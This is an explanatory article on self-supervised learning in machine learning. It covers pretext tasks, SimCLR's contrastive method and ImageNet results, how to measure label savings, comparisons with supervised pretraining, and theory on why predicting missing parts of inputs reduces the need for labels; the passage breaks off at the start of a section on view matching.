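# Why self-supervised learning needs fewer manual labels, and what data structure alone cannot teach

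## Labels, pretext tasks and how a representation is tested

Self-supervised learning trains a machine-learning model on questions that the data already answer, so nobody has to write the answers down. For example, a program hides a word in a sentence and trains the model to predict it, or cuts two crops from one photograph and trains the model to produce similar descriptions of them. Developers then adapt the model to the job they want done, such as finding a tumour in a scan, using a set of human answers that they hope can be small. Large language models start out this way, and researchers have tried the same approach on photographs, speech, animal movement, brain recordings and DNA. The approach can remove anywhere from none to most of the need for human answers.

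### Labels and what they cost

A *label* is an answer that a person attaches to an example, such as the word "dog" for a photograph, a transcript for a recording, or a diagnosis for a scan. In *supervised learning*, a model learns from examples paired with labels. The model is usually a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It turns an example into an output, which the training program compares with the label. When they differ, the program shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, compares this process in his lecture slides *Energy-Based Learning* (2021) to walking down a mountain in fog, always taking the steepest way down.

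Supervised learning works well where labels are plentiful, but large networks need a great many. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, point out that current networks easily *overfit* a million images (they fit the quirks of those images and do worse on new ones) and are beginning to need hundreds of millions of labelled images. Some labels also require a doctor, and *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) names medicine as a field where learning without labels would be especially useful. Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), an article by LeCun and Ishan Misra, notes that there is not enough labelled data for translation from languages with few written texts. The problem remains for language models. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, LeCun calls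 it "ridiculously expensive" to have experts write model answers for an ever wider range of questions.

### The two-stage recipe

In *pretraining*, developers train an *encoder* on a *pretext task*, one that a program can create and grade from the data alone. The encoder is the network that turns an input into a list of numbers, called the input's *representation*. A *feature* is one of those numbers or a direction in the space they define. Developers then add a small new output layer to the encoder and train with labels on the *downstream task*, the one they care about. They usually discard the part of the network that produced the pretext answers.

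Most pretext tasks belong to one of three families:

- **Predict a missing part.** The program hides some words of a text or some patches of an image, and the model fills them in from the rest.
- **Match two views.** The program makes two altered copies of one photograph, say with different crops and colours, and the encoder learns to give both nearly the same representation.
- **Predict what comes next.** The model sees the start of a text, a recording or a video and predicts the next piece.

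Self-supervised learning assumes that doing well on the pretext task requires features that the downstream task also needs. Meta AI gives the example of a sentence in which one animal chases another in the savanna, with both animals' names blanked out. To fill the blanks well, a model has to learn that lions chase wildebeest in the savanna, while cats chase mice in kitchens. The assumption fails when a model can get good answers some other way, which researchers call a *shortcut*.

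Matching views also allows an extreme shortcut, in which the encoder gives every input the same output, such as a list of zeros. Two views of one photograph then match perfectly and the training error is as low as it can go, but the representation carries no information. This is called *collapse*. Contrastive methods prevent it by also pushing the representations of different photographs apart. Other methods make the two copies of the network slightly different, or penalise redundancy among the numbers in the representation. A model that has to reproduce hidden pixels or words cannot succeed this way, because the right answers differ from one input to the next. Collapse becomes possible again when the model has to predict a representation that the encoder itself produced, as LeCun explains in the conversation with Manyika.

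### The claims and the cake

Advocates say the recipe should need fewer labels for a given accuracy. They also say it should *transfer* better, meaning that one representation should serve many tasks, whereas an encoder trained on labels may keep only the information needed to predict those labels. Their third claim is that it can use far more data. Meta AI pretrained its SEER model on a billion unlabelled Instagram images, and after fine-tuning with labels the model reached 84.2 per cent on ImageNet, the standard test of sorting photographs into categories.

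LeCun made the programme's best-known statement at a conference in 2016: "If intelligence is a cake, the bulk of the cake is unsupervised learning". Supervised learning was the icing, and reinforcement learning, which works from rewards, was the cherry. The news site Synced (2019) reported that he replaced "unsupervised" with "self-supervised" in 2019. His later article with Misra explains that the older word suggests a model gets no feedback, when it gets far more than labels provide. For example, a label picks one category for a photograph, while hiding three quarters of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph leaves more than 110,000 colour values to predict.

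But most of those values have no bearing on whether the photograph shows a dog, so their number does not determine how many labels they can replace. In *Rethinking supervised learning*, Hernandez-Garcia (2020) also objects to the vocabulary, arguing that learning always needs an *inductive bias*, a built-in preference for some solutions over others, and that purely unsupervised learning is an illusion. That seems right, and it matters in practice because whoever decides that two crops of a photograph should count as the same has already given the encoder information about the downstream task. LeCun had hoped for success with video, and he told Manyika that he did not expect it to come mainly in text.

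### Putting a number on the saving

Newell and Deng (2020), in *How Useful is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?*, turn "fewer labels" into a formula. Let *a*(*n*) be the accuracy of a network trained from scratch on *n* labels, and *a*ₚ(*n*) the accuracy of the same network when it starts from pretraining and then trains on *n* labels. Find the number *m* of labels at which training from scratch catches up, so that *a*(*m*) = *a*ₚ(*n*). The saving is then

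*U*(*n*) = *m*/*n* − 1.

If a pretrained network needs 100 labels to reach an accuracy that takes 500 labels when training from scratch, *U*(100) is 4. A saving of zero means that pretraining did not reduce the number of labels needed. The saving is infinite if training from scratch cannot reach the same accuracy with any number of labels.

The saving depends on *n*, the number of labels. Newell and Deng tested four pretext tasks on artificial images they had rendered of ten kinds of object, which let them generate as many labels as they wanted. The saving was large with few labels but shrank towards zero as they added more, and it usually reached zero while both networks were still improving. They infer that pretraining mostly protects against overfitting.

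Their main network was small, though, and they found larger savings with a bigger one. Kaiming He and colleagues later pretrained a far larger network on ImageNet as a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden patches of images. After further training on all the labels, it reached 85.9 per cent accuracy, against 82.6 for the same network trained from scratch. So pretraining can still help with more than a million labels if the network is big enough to overfit them.

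### Linear probes, fine-tuning and few-shot tests

Researchers test an encoder in several ways. For a *linear probe*, they freeze the encoder and train only a linear classifier, which scores each category by a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. A classifier that simple can do little on its own, so its accuracy depends heavily on the representation. In *fine-tuning*, they train the encoder's weights too, which takes much more computation. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (Marks, Knott and colleagues, 2024) defines *few-shot* testing as fine-tuning on a fraction of the labels, typically one or ten per cent.

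These tests can rank the same encoders in opposite orders. He and colleagues compared their masked autoencoder with MoCo v3, a view-matching method, on the same large network. MoCo v3 led under a linear probe, 77.6 per cent to 75.8, but the masked autoencoder led after fine-tuning, 85.9 to 84.1. Newell and Deng found a more extreme reversal. One of their pretext tasks was to identify whether an image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. On their hardest images, a linear probe on the resulting encoder scored 32.9 per cent, against 74.5 for a view-matching method called AMDIM, yet after fine-tuning the rotation encoder saved more labels than AMDIM.

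This is probably because a weighted sum can use only information that the representation holds in a simple form. An encoder may hold the same information in a more complex form, which a little retraining can simplify. When He and colleagues retrained just the last of their network's 24 blocks, accuracy rose from 73.5 to 81.0 per cent.

According to the survey *Know Your Self-supervised Learning* (2023), papers on view matching tend to report linear probes and papers on missing parts tend to report fine-tuning, so their headline figures often can't be compared. Marks and colleagues, who ran 26 pretrained models through the same tests, doubt that the two families learn different kinds of feature, because when a view-matching method moved from an older convolutional network to a transformer, its fine-tuning score rose relative to its probe score, much as for the missing-part methods. The two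 tests can also agree. *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners* (2020) reports a roughly linear relation between probe and fine-tuning accuracy across network sizes under one method.

Marks and colleagues found that the linear probe on ImageNet best predicted, on average, how encoders ranked on eleven other datasets. Fine-tuning on ten per cent of the labels better predicted how they ranked after fine-tuning on new data. Of these measures, few-shot accuracy also comes closest to testing whether self-supervised learning saves labels, because it is measured with different numbers of labels.

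### Four comparisons

A high score after pretraining does not show that pretraining saved any labels. For that, the pretrained encoder has to beat some alternatives.

The most obvious alternative is the same encoder trained on the labels alone. Comparing against it tests whether the available labels were already enough, and Newell and Deng's formula requires it. This baseline needs as much care as the pretrained model. The large network used by He and colleagues did well from scratch only after they worked out a special training recipe. In *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) also tuned the architecture of the labels-only models. On genomics and satellite-image tasks, fairly ordinary convolutional networks then matched or beat large pretrained models. They also found that many of the papers introducing such pretrained models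 had compared them only with one another.

The *random-initialisation control* puts a probe on the same encoder with random, untrained weights, to test whether the architecture and the probe alone could explain the result. Random weights still compute many mixtures of the input, and the architecture already favours some patterns over others, so a probe can often find something useful among them. Pretraining made a clear difference in one test on EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, but almost none in another. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the encoder REVE scored 0.793 on one dataset with its pretrained weights and 0.691 with random ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Another encoder, BIOT, scored 0.836 with pretrained weights and 0.835 with random ones at telling people with Alzheimer's disease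 from healthy people. If the random encoder is also trained, the control becomes the labels-only comparison. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) keeps the two comparisons separate for that reason. A frozen probe measures the quality of the representation, while the gain after fine-tuning measures how good a starting point the weights are.

Self-supervised pretraining can also be compared with **supervised pretraining on another dataset**. If an encoder trained on somebody else's labelled photographs does just as well on the new task, the benefit comes from reusing features in general, not from self-supervision in particular. The evidence is mixed. On COCO, a test of locating objects in photographs, He and colleagues reported 53.3 for their masked autoencoder and 49.3 for both supervised pretraining on ImageNet and MoCo v3, another self-supervised method.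 Marks and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which supervised pretraining beat all four self-supervised methods after fine-tuning on new datasets. The content of the pretraining data also matters. In *Self-supervised visual learning in the low-data regime*, Konstantakos, Cani and colleagues (2024) found that for specialised tasks, a small amount of self-supervised pretraining on images from the same field beat large-scale pretraining on general images.

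Finally, comparison with **a simple method without deep learning** tests whether the task needs a learned representation at all. Xu and colleagues tried autoregression, a century-old technique that forecasts the next value of a series as a weighted sum of past values. An earlier automated version used at most five past values and did poorly. When they allowed up to 512, it matched or beat every openly available pretrained forecaster on a standard set of tasks.

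Chen (2026), in *Self-supervised behavior encoders rarely beat a training-free baseline*, did something similar for animal movement. Without training a neural network, Chen summarised the tracked positions and speeds of each animal's body parts using averages, spreads and histograms over several lengths of time. With a linear classifier on top, this summary beat a pretrained encoder called BAMS by 23.2 points at recognising what pairs of mice were doing. The lead disappeared when Chen used a classifier that could itself combine information over time, but BAMS then did about as well with random weights as with trained ones. When labels were scarcest, with only two labelled videos to learn from, BAMS and several other pretrained encoders beat the summary.

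## SimCLR: classifying ImageNet with one per cent of the labels

SimCLR is a view-matching method from a team at Google. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, pretrained networks on ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs without using the labels. They then fine-tuned the networks on one per cent of the labels, about 13 for each of the thousand categories. Their widest network classified 64.1 per cent of new photographs correctly, compared with 25.4 per cent for a standard network trained on one per cent of the labels alone. Part of that gap is due to the size of the network, but SimCLR's accuracy was still 24 points higher when both networks were the same size.

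### From a photograph to a representation

Pretraining repeats four steps on one batch of photographs after another:

1. The program cuts a random crop from each photograph, covering anywhere from 8 to 100 per cent of its area, and resizes it to a standard size. It flips half the crops left to right, distorts the colours of most of them, turns some grey and blurs half. It does all this twice per photograph, which gives two views.
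2. The encoder turns each view into a representation of 2,048 numbers. In the basic version it is a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 24 million parameters.
3. A *projection head*, a small network with one hidden layer, turns the 2,048 numbers into 128.
4. A *contrastive loss* compares these shorter lists. It is low when the two views of one photograph have similar lists and views of different photographs have dissimilar ones. The program adjusts the encoder and the head together to lower it.

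After pretraining, Chen and colleagues discarded the projection head, because a linear probe scored over 10 points higher on the head's input than on its output. They suspected that the loss trains the head to remove whatever differs between two views, even if a later task needs it. To check, they rotated some views during pretraining and then trained a small classifier to predict the rotation. It was right 67.6 per cent of the time from the head's input but only 25.6 per cent from its output, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

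### The loss for one pair

The loss measures how similar two lists are by the cosine of the angle between them, which runs from −1 to 1. Take one view. Let *s*₊ be its similarity to its partner, the other view of the same photograph, and let *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ be its similarities to the views of all the other photographs in the batch, called *negatives*. The loss for that view is

ℓ = −ln [ exp(*s*₊/τ) / ( exp(*s*₊/τ) + exp(*s*₁/τ) + … + exp(*s*ₖ/τ) ) ].

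The fraction works like the probability of picking the right partner from all the candidates. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. The constant τ, called the *temperature*, controls how much the most similar negatives outweigh the rest.

A batch of two photographs has four views, so each view has one partner and two negatives. Suppose the similarity is 0.8 for the partner and 0.6 and 0.1 for the negatives, and τ is 0.1. The three terms are e⁸ ≈ 2,981, e⁶ ≈ 403 and e¹ ≈ 3. The fraction is 2,981/3,387 ≈ 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. Nearly all of that loss comes from the negative at 0.6, whose term is about 150 times that of the other negative, so training mainly pushes the closer negative away. If its similarity fell to 0.3, the loss would drop to about 0.008. With τ = 1, the two negatives would count much more equally. Chen and colleagues got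 a linear-probe accuracy of 64.4 per cent at τ = 0.1 and 58.0 per cent at τ = 1.

Chen and colleagues usually used batches of 4,096 photographs, which gave each view 8,190 negatives. ImageNet has a thousand categories, so each batch has about four photographs per category, and the loss pushes apart two pictures of the same breed of dog as well as pictures of a dog and a teapot. The method still works, but doing better at the matching task does not guarantee a better representation. When they replaced the cosine with a plain dot product of the two lists, the network picked the right partner more often (92.1 per cent of the time, against 87.8), but linear-probe accuracy fell from 64.4 to 57.0 per cent.

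### Why cropping needs colour changes

Two crops of a forest photograph, one of leaves and one of moss, may have no object in common, but both are mostly green. Chen and colleagues plotted how often each brightness value occurred in several crops of two photographs. The plots looked alike for crops of the same photograph and different for crops of different ones. A network could therefore pair up crops by their colours without recognising anything in them. Distorting the colours of each crop separately prevents this.

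The histograms show only that the shortcut was available, but the training results suggest that the network took it. With only one kind of alteration, the network matched views almost perfectly but learned poor representations. Combining cropping with colour distortion made the matching harder and the representations much better. Accuracy rose with the strength of the distortion, from 59.6 per cent at one-eighth strength to 63.2 per cent at full strength. The same increase lowered the accuracy of a network trained on labels from 77.0 to 75.7 per cent, probably because training on labels already penalises a network for relying on colour where colour is misleading.

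Somebody has to choose these augmentations. Chen and colleagues chose theirs by comparing linear probes trained on all of ImageNet's labels, so the one-per-cent scores depend partly on labels that were not used in fine-tuning. The choice need not be repeated if the same augmentations suit the next task, but *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (2020) points out that augmentations can hurt performance when a task depends on something they train the encoder to ignore.

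### One, ten and a hundred per cent of the labels

A few months later the same team published SimCLR v2 in *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners*. The main change was bigger networks, with up to 152 layers and 795 million parameters. The team also made the projection head deeper and kept its first layer for fine-tuning when labels were scarce. The table gives the percentage of new ImageNet photographs that each network classified correctly. The SimCLR rows use a wider set of augmentations than the standard one, which raised accuracy by up to about one percentage point.

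| Network | Training | 1% of labels | 10% of labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (24 million parameters) | Labels only | 25.4 | 56.4 | 76.6 |
| ResNet-50 | SimCLR | 49.4 | 66.1 | 76.0 |
| ResNet-50 | SimCLR v2 | 57.9 | 68.4 | 76.3 |
| Four times as wide (375 million) | Labels only | – | – | 78.4 |
| Four times as wide | SimCLR | 64.1 | 74.8 | 80.4 |
| Largest (795 million) | Labels only | – | – | 80.5 |
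| Largest | SimCLR v2 | 74.9 | 80.1 | 83.1 |
| Largest | SimCLR v2 and self-distillation | 76.6 | 80.9 | – |

Applying Newell and Deng's formula to the ResNet-50 rows gives a rough estimate of the saving, *U*. With one per cent of the labels, SimCLR v2 beat the labels-only network trained on ten per cent, so *U* was more than 9. With ten per cent, SimCLR v2 reached 68.4. The labels-only network would need between ten per cent and all of the labels to match that, so *U* was between 0 and 9. With all the labels, *U* was zero.

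The largest network did not lose its advantage in this way. With a tenth of the labels, it came within half a point of the same network trained from scratch on all of them, and with all the labels it was 2.6 points ahead. Going from the smallest network to the largest added 17 points for SimCLR v2 with one per cent of the labels, but only 4 for networks trained from scratch on all the labels. This is surprising, because a bigger network can overfit a few labels more easily. The team conjectures that bigger networks learn more general features, which are more likely to include the ones a task needs, but says this needs further work.

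The labels-only scores depend heavily on how carefully the network is trained. The 25.4 per cent comes from an earlier study that tried many settings. The SimCLR v2 team got only 12.3 per cent when it trained a ResNet-50 on one per cent of the labels without strong augmentation or extra regularisation. The gain from pretraining would have looked even larger against that lower score.

### Using the unlabelled photographs twice

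The last row of the table adds *self-distillation*. The fine-tuned network, called the teacher, gives every training photograph a probability for each of the thousand categories. A new network of the same design, the student, learns to reproduce those probabilities without seeing any human labels. This raised accuracy from 74.9 to 76.6 per cent with one per cent of the labels, and from 80.1 to 80.9 with ten per cent. A ResNet-50 trained on all the labels also scores 76.6 per cent, but the student is more than thirty times as large.

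The student can also be smaller than the teacher. A ResNet-50 that learned from the largest network reached 73.9 per cent accuracy with one per cent of the labels. With ten per cent it reached 77.5, better than the same ResNet-50 trained on every label. Most of the benefit came from the unlabelled photographs. In a test with a mid-sized teacher and one per cent of the labels, a ResNet-50 scored 12.3 per cent from the labels alone and 23.6 when it also learned the teacher's answers for the labelled photographs. It scored 69.0 when it learned the teacher's answers for all the photographs.

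Methods that use unlabelled photographs only in this second way can do well without a pretext task. FixMatch, which trains a network on its own confident guesses about unlabelled photographs, reached 71.5 per cent with a ResNet-50 and ten per cent of the labels, compared with 68.4 per cent for SimCLR v2 before distillation. So with ten per cent of the labels and a network of that size, unlabelled photographs were valuable, but contrastive pretraining was not the best way to use them. The comparison lists no FixMatch score for one per cent of the labels, where a network's early guesses are much worse.

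All these photographs also came from ImageNet, so people had already selected them to show the thousand categories. The SimCLR v2 team notes that such a carefully curated collection may not reflect real applications.

These scores are from 2020, and later encoders, including the masked autoencoder described in the previous section, have passed them. DINOv2, which Meta released in 2023, reached 86.5 per cent with only a linear probe, compared with 79.8 per cent for the largest SimCLR v2 network. DINOv2 was larger and had trained on about 142 million photographs. The probe used all of ImageNet's labels, so the score shows that representations have improved but not how few labels a network now needs.

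### When labels are plentiful

The saving for a ResNet-50 vanished by the time it had all of ImageNet's labels. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) shows more precisely where this happens on another task, finding and outlining objects in the COCO photographs. It compares networks pretrained on ImageNet with networks that started from random weights. The pretraining was supervised, so the comparison tests how much previously learned features help on a new task, not self-supervision in particular. The paper scores the networks by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a network finds most of the objects and raises few false alarms.

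With all 118,000 labelled COCO photographs, the pretrained network scored 41.1 and the one trained from scratch scored 41.3. Training from scratch took about three times as many steps, which may be why earlier researchers thought pretraining was necessary. The scores were also nearly equal with 10,000 photographs, at 26.0 and 25.9. With 3,500, the pretrained network scored 16.0 and the other 9.3, and with 1,000 they scored 9.9 and 3.5. The network trained from scratch fitted those 1,000 photographs just as well as the pretrained one but did far worse on new ones. This is consistent with Newell and Deng's view that pretraining mostly protects against overfitting.

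Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training*, repeated the comparison with a stronger network and heavier augmentation. They also tested *self-training*, in which a network trained on COCO labels the objects in ImageNet photographs and a second network learns from both sets. Their average-precision scores were:

| Start | 20% of COCO labels | 50% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
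| Random weights | 30.7 | 39.6 | 44.3 |
| Supervised ImageNet pretraining | 33.3 | 38.8 | 43.3 |
| Random weights and self-training | 34.1 | 41.4 | 45.6 |

Pretraining improved accuracy with a fifth of the labels, about 24,000 photographs, and reduced it with half of them or more. The effect also depended on augmentation. With all the labels, pretraining added 0.3 points when augmentation was limited to flips and crops, but subtracted one point when augmentation was strongest. Augmentation adds variety to the photographs a network already has, so it probably provides some of the same protection against overfitting as pretraining. Zoph and colleagues also found that SimCLR pretraining performed much like supervised pretraining, including the loss of accuracy when labels were plentiful.

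The number of labelled photographs at which pretraining stops helping therefore varies. It was below 10,000 for He, Girshick and Dollár and above 20,000 for Zoph and colleagues, who used a different network and different augmentation. It may also depend on the pretext task, since the masked autoencoder later beat supervised pretraining on COCO. Self-training, by contrast, helped at every dataset size Zoph and colleagues tried, and its gains largely added to those from pretraining. One advantage of self-training is that it trains the second network to find objects, the task it will be tested on.

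### Transfer to other photographs

SimCLR's best scores are on ImageNet, the same collection of photographs it pretrained on. Chen and colleagues also tested their widest network on twelve other datasets and compared it with an equally large network pretrained with ImageNet's labels. After fine-tuning, SimCLR was significantly better on five datasets, worse on two and about the same on five. When both networks were ordinary ResNet-50s, the supervised one did better on ten of the twelve.

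SimCLR's representation was weakest on *fine-grained* categories, which differ only in small details. Under a linear probe, even the widest network scored 60.0 per cent on models of car, against 68.8 for supervised pretraining, and 48.4 on species of bird, against 56.4. In *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021), Cole and colleagues also found that contrastive pretraining did much worse than supervised pretraining on fine-grained categories. Fine-tuning on all the labels closed the gap, with SimCLR at 92.1 per cent on cars and 78.2 on birds. But a network trained from scratch on the same labels scored 91.3 and 77.0, so neither kind of pretraining was saving many labels at that point.

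*How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales, 2020) is the widest comparison, covering 13 self-supervised encoders and 40 tasks. All the encoders were ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, and the baseline was a ResNet-50 pretrained with the labels. The best self-supervised encoders outperformed this baseline when the new task had many labels. Over eleven datasets, the best averaged 78.9 per cent under a linear probe, against 73.8 for the supervised network, although the original SimCLR averaged 72.6.

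The ranking changed when labels were scarce. Ericsson and colleagues gave each encoder five categories with 20 labelled photographs in each. On cars, the supervised network scored 82.7 per cent, the best self-supervised encoder 71.0 and SimCLR v2 64.3. The supervised network also led on aircraft and pets. Self-supervised encoders did better on images unlike ImageNet's. The best one scored 96.6 per cent on diseased crops, compared with 93.1 for the supervised network, and 53.8 on skin lesions, compared with 48.8. An encoder's ImageNet score was little or no help in predicting its score on skin lesions.

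This weakens the case for self-supervision on everyday photographs. ImageNet is already labelled and encoders trained on those labels are free to download, so a developer with a hundred labelled photographs of cars would have done better to start from one of them. For a hundred labelled images of skin lesions, a self-supervised encoder would have been the better choice. However, the study used a standard supervised network, and Ericsson and colleagues could not control how long each encoder was trained or which augmentations were used. Chen and colleagues found that their supervised network transferred better to some datasets when they trained it longer and with heavier augmentation, so the lead of self-supervised encoders on tasks with many labels may be partly due to a weak supervised baseline.

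Colour may explain some of the weakness on fine-grained categories, since bird species often differ in plumage and SimCLR's pretraining repeatedly changes the colours of images. Ericsson and colleagues found that the top self-supervised encoders preserved colour less well than supervised ones. But *The Influences of Color and Shape Features in Visual Contrastive Learning* (2023) seems to find that contrastive representations rely more on colour than supervised ones and contain less information about shape. Both findings could be true if colour distortion destroys the exact shade but leaves enough general colouring to help match views. Neither establishes whether colour explains SimCLR's lower accuracy on birds.

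### Pretraining first or training on both at once

SimCLR finishes training on the unlabelled photographs before it uses any labels. In *joint training*, the program instead minimises the sum of the pretext loss and the error on the labelled examples, so the labels can influence from the start which features the encoder learns. *Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Munia, Nayla and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches for eight pretext tasks on eleven datasets.

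On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories, joint training with SimCLR's loss reached 82.5 per cent accuracy with all the labels, while pretraining first reached 72.7. With a tenth of the labels, pretraining first did slightly better, with 69.9 per cent against 68.1. When the pretext task was restoring the colours of a grey photograph, joint training reached 77.2 per cent even with a tenth of the labels, while pretraining first reached 43.9.

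Most of these comparisons give joint training an advantage, because Munia and colleagues froze the pretrained encoder and trained only a small classifier, while joint training could adjust the whole network to the labels. Freezing alone can lower accuracy by several points. Ericsson and colleagues found that fine-tuning the original SimCLR encoder, instead of freezing it, raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.2 to 97.1 per cent. The CIFAR-10 comparison with joint training also used small networks and a single random starting point, so the 1.8-point difference with a tenth of the labels could be due to chance.

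Pretraining first had a clearer advantage when the test photographs came from another source. Munia and colleagues trained networks to pick out informative photographs in social-media posts about disasters, then tested them on a separate collection. With a tenth of the labels, SimCLR scored 80.4 per cent after pretraining first and 67.7 per cent after joint training. The labels probably made the jointly trained encoder fit peculiarities of the first collection.

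Their fairest test was object detection on COCO, where they fine-tuned the whole network after pretraining. Most methods scored within half a point of each other whichever way they were trained, and joint training took up to 80 per cent less time.

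## Forty face attributes: which tasks survive when two views must agree

SimCLR greatly reduced the number of labels needed for ImageNet's own categories but did worse than supervised pretraining at telling car models apart. Theorists try to explain such differences by working out which features a pretext task makes an encoder keep. If those features already separate the categories of the later task, a few labels are enough to name them. If not, the classifier has to learn most of the distinction from labels. In *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026) did this analysis for view matching and tested their account on 40 attributes of celebrity faces.

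### Two clusters and two labels

Suppose an encoder maps photographs of cats and dogs to points on a plane, and the points form two tight, widely separated clusters, one for each animal. The clusters can be found from unlabelled photographs, so one labelled photograph from each is enough to name them. Every new photograph can then take the label of the nearer cluster. But if the task is to tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones, and each cluster contains both, the clusters don't help.

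Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data*, give an example that is harder than two clusters. Their points lie on two flat discs that intersect in three-dimensional space. Each disc holds one class, and only 15 points have labels. A standard classifier trained on those labels was right about 70 per cent of the time. It did no better when it also trained on its own guesses for the unlabelled points. Kernel principal component analysis, an older method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most, did not improve with more unlabelled points either.

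VICReg, a view-matching method that penalises redundant features, improved as the number of unlabelled points rose from 10 to 1,000. One kind of view hid each coordinate with a probability of one half. The other rotated each point within its own disc, which requires already knowing which disc the point is on. Esser and colleagues call this second kind hypothetical.

### Predicting one part of an input from another

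The clearest explanation of why pretraining saves labels concerns pretext tasks that predict a missing part of the input. In *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, Lee, Lei and colleagues (2021) consider a model that sees one part of an input, *x*₁, and predicts the other, *x*₂. Their key assumption is *conditional independence*, which means that, given the class *y*, *x*₁ carries no further information about *x*₂. Their example is sorting pictures into deserts, forests and seas, with the background colour as the part to predict. Once you know a picture shows the sea, the rest of it adds little about the colour.

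Training with squared error pushes the prediction towards the average of *x*₂ among all inputs with the same *x*₁. Call this average ψ(*x*₁), and split it up by class:

ψ(*x*₁) = Σ P(*y* | *x*₁) × (average of *x*₂ given *x*₁ and *y*) = Σ P(*y* | *x*₁) × (average of *x*₂ given *y*).

The sums run over the classes. The first step holds for any data. The second uses conditional independence, since within a class *x*₁ doesn't change the average of *x*₂. So the best prediction is a sum of fixed class averages, weighted by the class probabilities.

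Suppose every picture shows either a desert or a sea, and *x*₂ is how blue the background is, from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.2 in deserts and 0.8 in seas. If a grey version of the picture shows a sea with probability *p*, the best guess at its blueness is 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), or 0.2 + 0.6*p*. We can therefore compute *p* from the model's output by subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.6, even though the model was never told which pictures show seas. For example, a guess of 0.65 means that *p* is 0.75. A linear probe can learn this conversion from a few labels, even if the model needed millions of parameters to make the guess from the picture.

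With more classes, the class averages must be linearly independent, meaning that no class average is a weighted sum of the others. If deserts and wheat fields had the same average colour, a model trained to predict colour could do so without learning to separate them.

Fewer labels are needed because there are fewer unknowns to estimate. The prediction may consist of thousands of numbers, such as the pixels of a missing patch, but with *k* classes all the predictions lie in a *k*-dimensional space. Lee and colleagues prove that, with *n* labels, a linear probe's error exceeds the unavoidable error by at most an amount proportional to *k*/*n*, apart from a logarithmic factor. The number of labels needed for a given accuracy therefore grows with the number of classes, not the size of the input. The proof assumes enough unlabelled data to learn ψ perfectly.

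A similar result holds for documents that mix several topics. Lee and colleagues use a standard model of text in which each document has its own mixture of *k* topics and each word is drawn independently from that mixture. The pretext task is to predict the words in the second half of a document from the first half. Although there are infinitely many possible mixtures, the number of labels needed grows only with *k*.

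### When the parts share more than the class

In most real data, the two parts of an input share much more than the class. Two halves of a photograph of a dog have the same lawn, the same light and the same individual dog. Teng, Huang and He (2021), in *Can Pretext-Based Self-Supervised Learning Be Boosted by Downstream Data?*, say that conditional independence rarely holds in practice. For data that follow a bell curve, they describe how the number of labeled examples needed grows with the number of values in the pretext target, rather than the number in the label, when independence fails. A grey patch of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 values, while a label has only a handful. Learning this way can still take fewer labeled examples than learning from the whole input, but most of the reduction is lost.

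Lee and colleagues allow for approximate independence. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on the extra error is

*d*/*n* + (ε² + δ²)/β².

Here *d* is the size of the pretext target and *n* is the number of labels. The quantity ε measures how much *x*₁ reveals about *x*₂ beyond what the class explains, δ measures how imperfectly the model learned the pretext task, and β is large when the target is closely tied to the class. Adding labels shrinks only *d*/*n*. The rest remains while the encoder is frozen, and Lee and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may be necessary to remove it.

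Hidden variables can make the independence assumption more realistic. For example, knowing a building's style and the position of its windows makes it much easier to fill in its missing front in a photograph than knowing only that it is a building. But more detailed hidden variables also require more labels. If they can take *m* values, the number needed grows with *k* × *m*, provided that the probe uses only the strongest directions in the representation.

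Lee and colleagues tried this on American school yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013. They cut out the middle of each portrait, roughly the face, and trained a network to fill it in from the surrounding rim. With the same small set of labels, a linear model on the filled-in faces then predicted the year of the portrait better than a ResNet-18 trained on the rims. The experiment did not force the face and the rim to be independent given the year.

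They also tried a simpler linear encoder on the same portraits, and it predicted the year better than the person's gender. Their measure of the dependence left between rim and face was 8.15 after accounting for the year and 9.32 after accounting for gender. So the year, which the encoder predicted better, also explained more of what the two parts share, but two tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

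A test with film reviews created independence artificially by pairing each review with another random review of the same class, positive or negative. Pretraining on these pairs helped, especially when few labels were available. This supports the theorem, but the method doesn't save labels, because making the pairs requires knowing the class of every review.

Teng and colleagues studied whether a small set of labels could restore the independence. They used a filter that learns from these labels to remove from *x*₁ whatever it shares with the pretext target apart from the class. They prove that a filter trained on far fewer labels than it has outputs can destroy information about the class, and then even unlimited labels at the later stage cannot bring the error down. More flexible filters need more labels. In their experiments, filters trained on too few labels also made the final accuracy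 significantly worse.

### Matching views keeps the most stable features

The independence assumption fits view matching even less well, because both views show the same dog on the same lawn. Luthra and colleagues don't assume independence, and instead ask which features take similar values on two views of one photograph.

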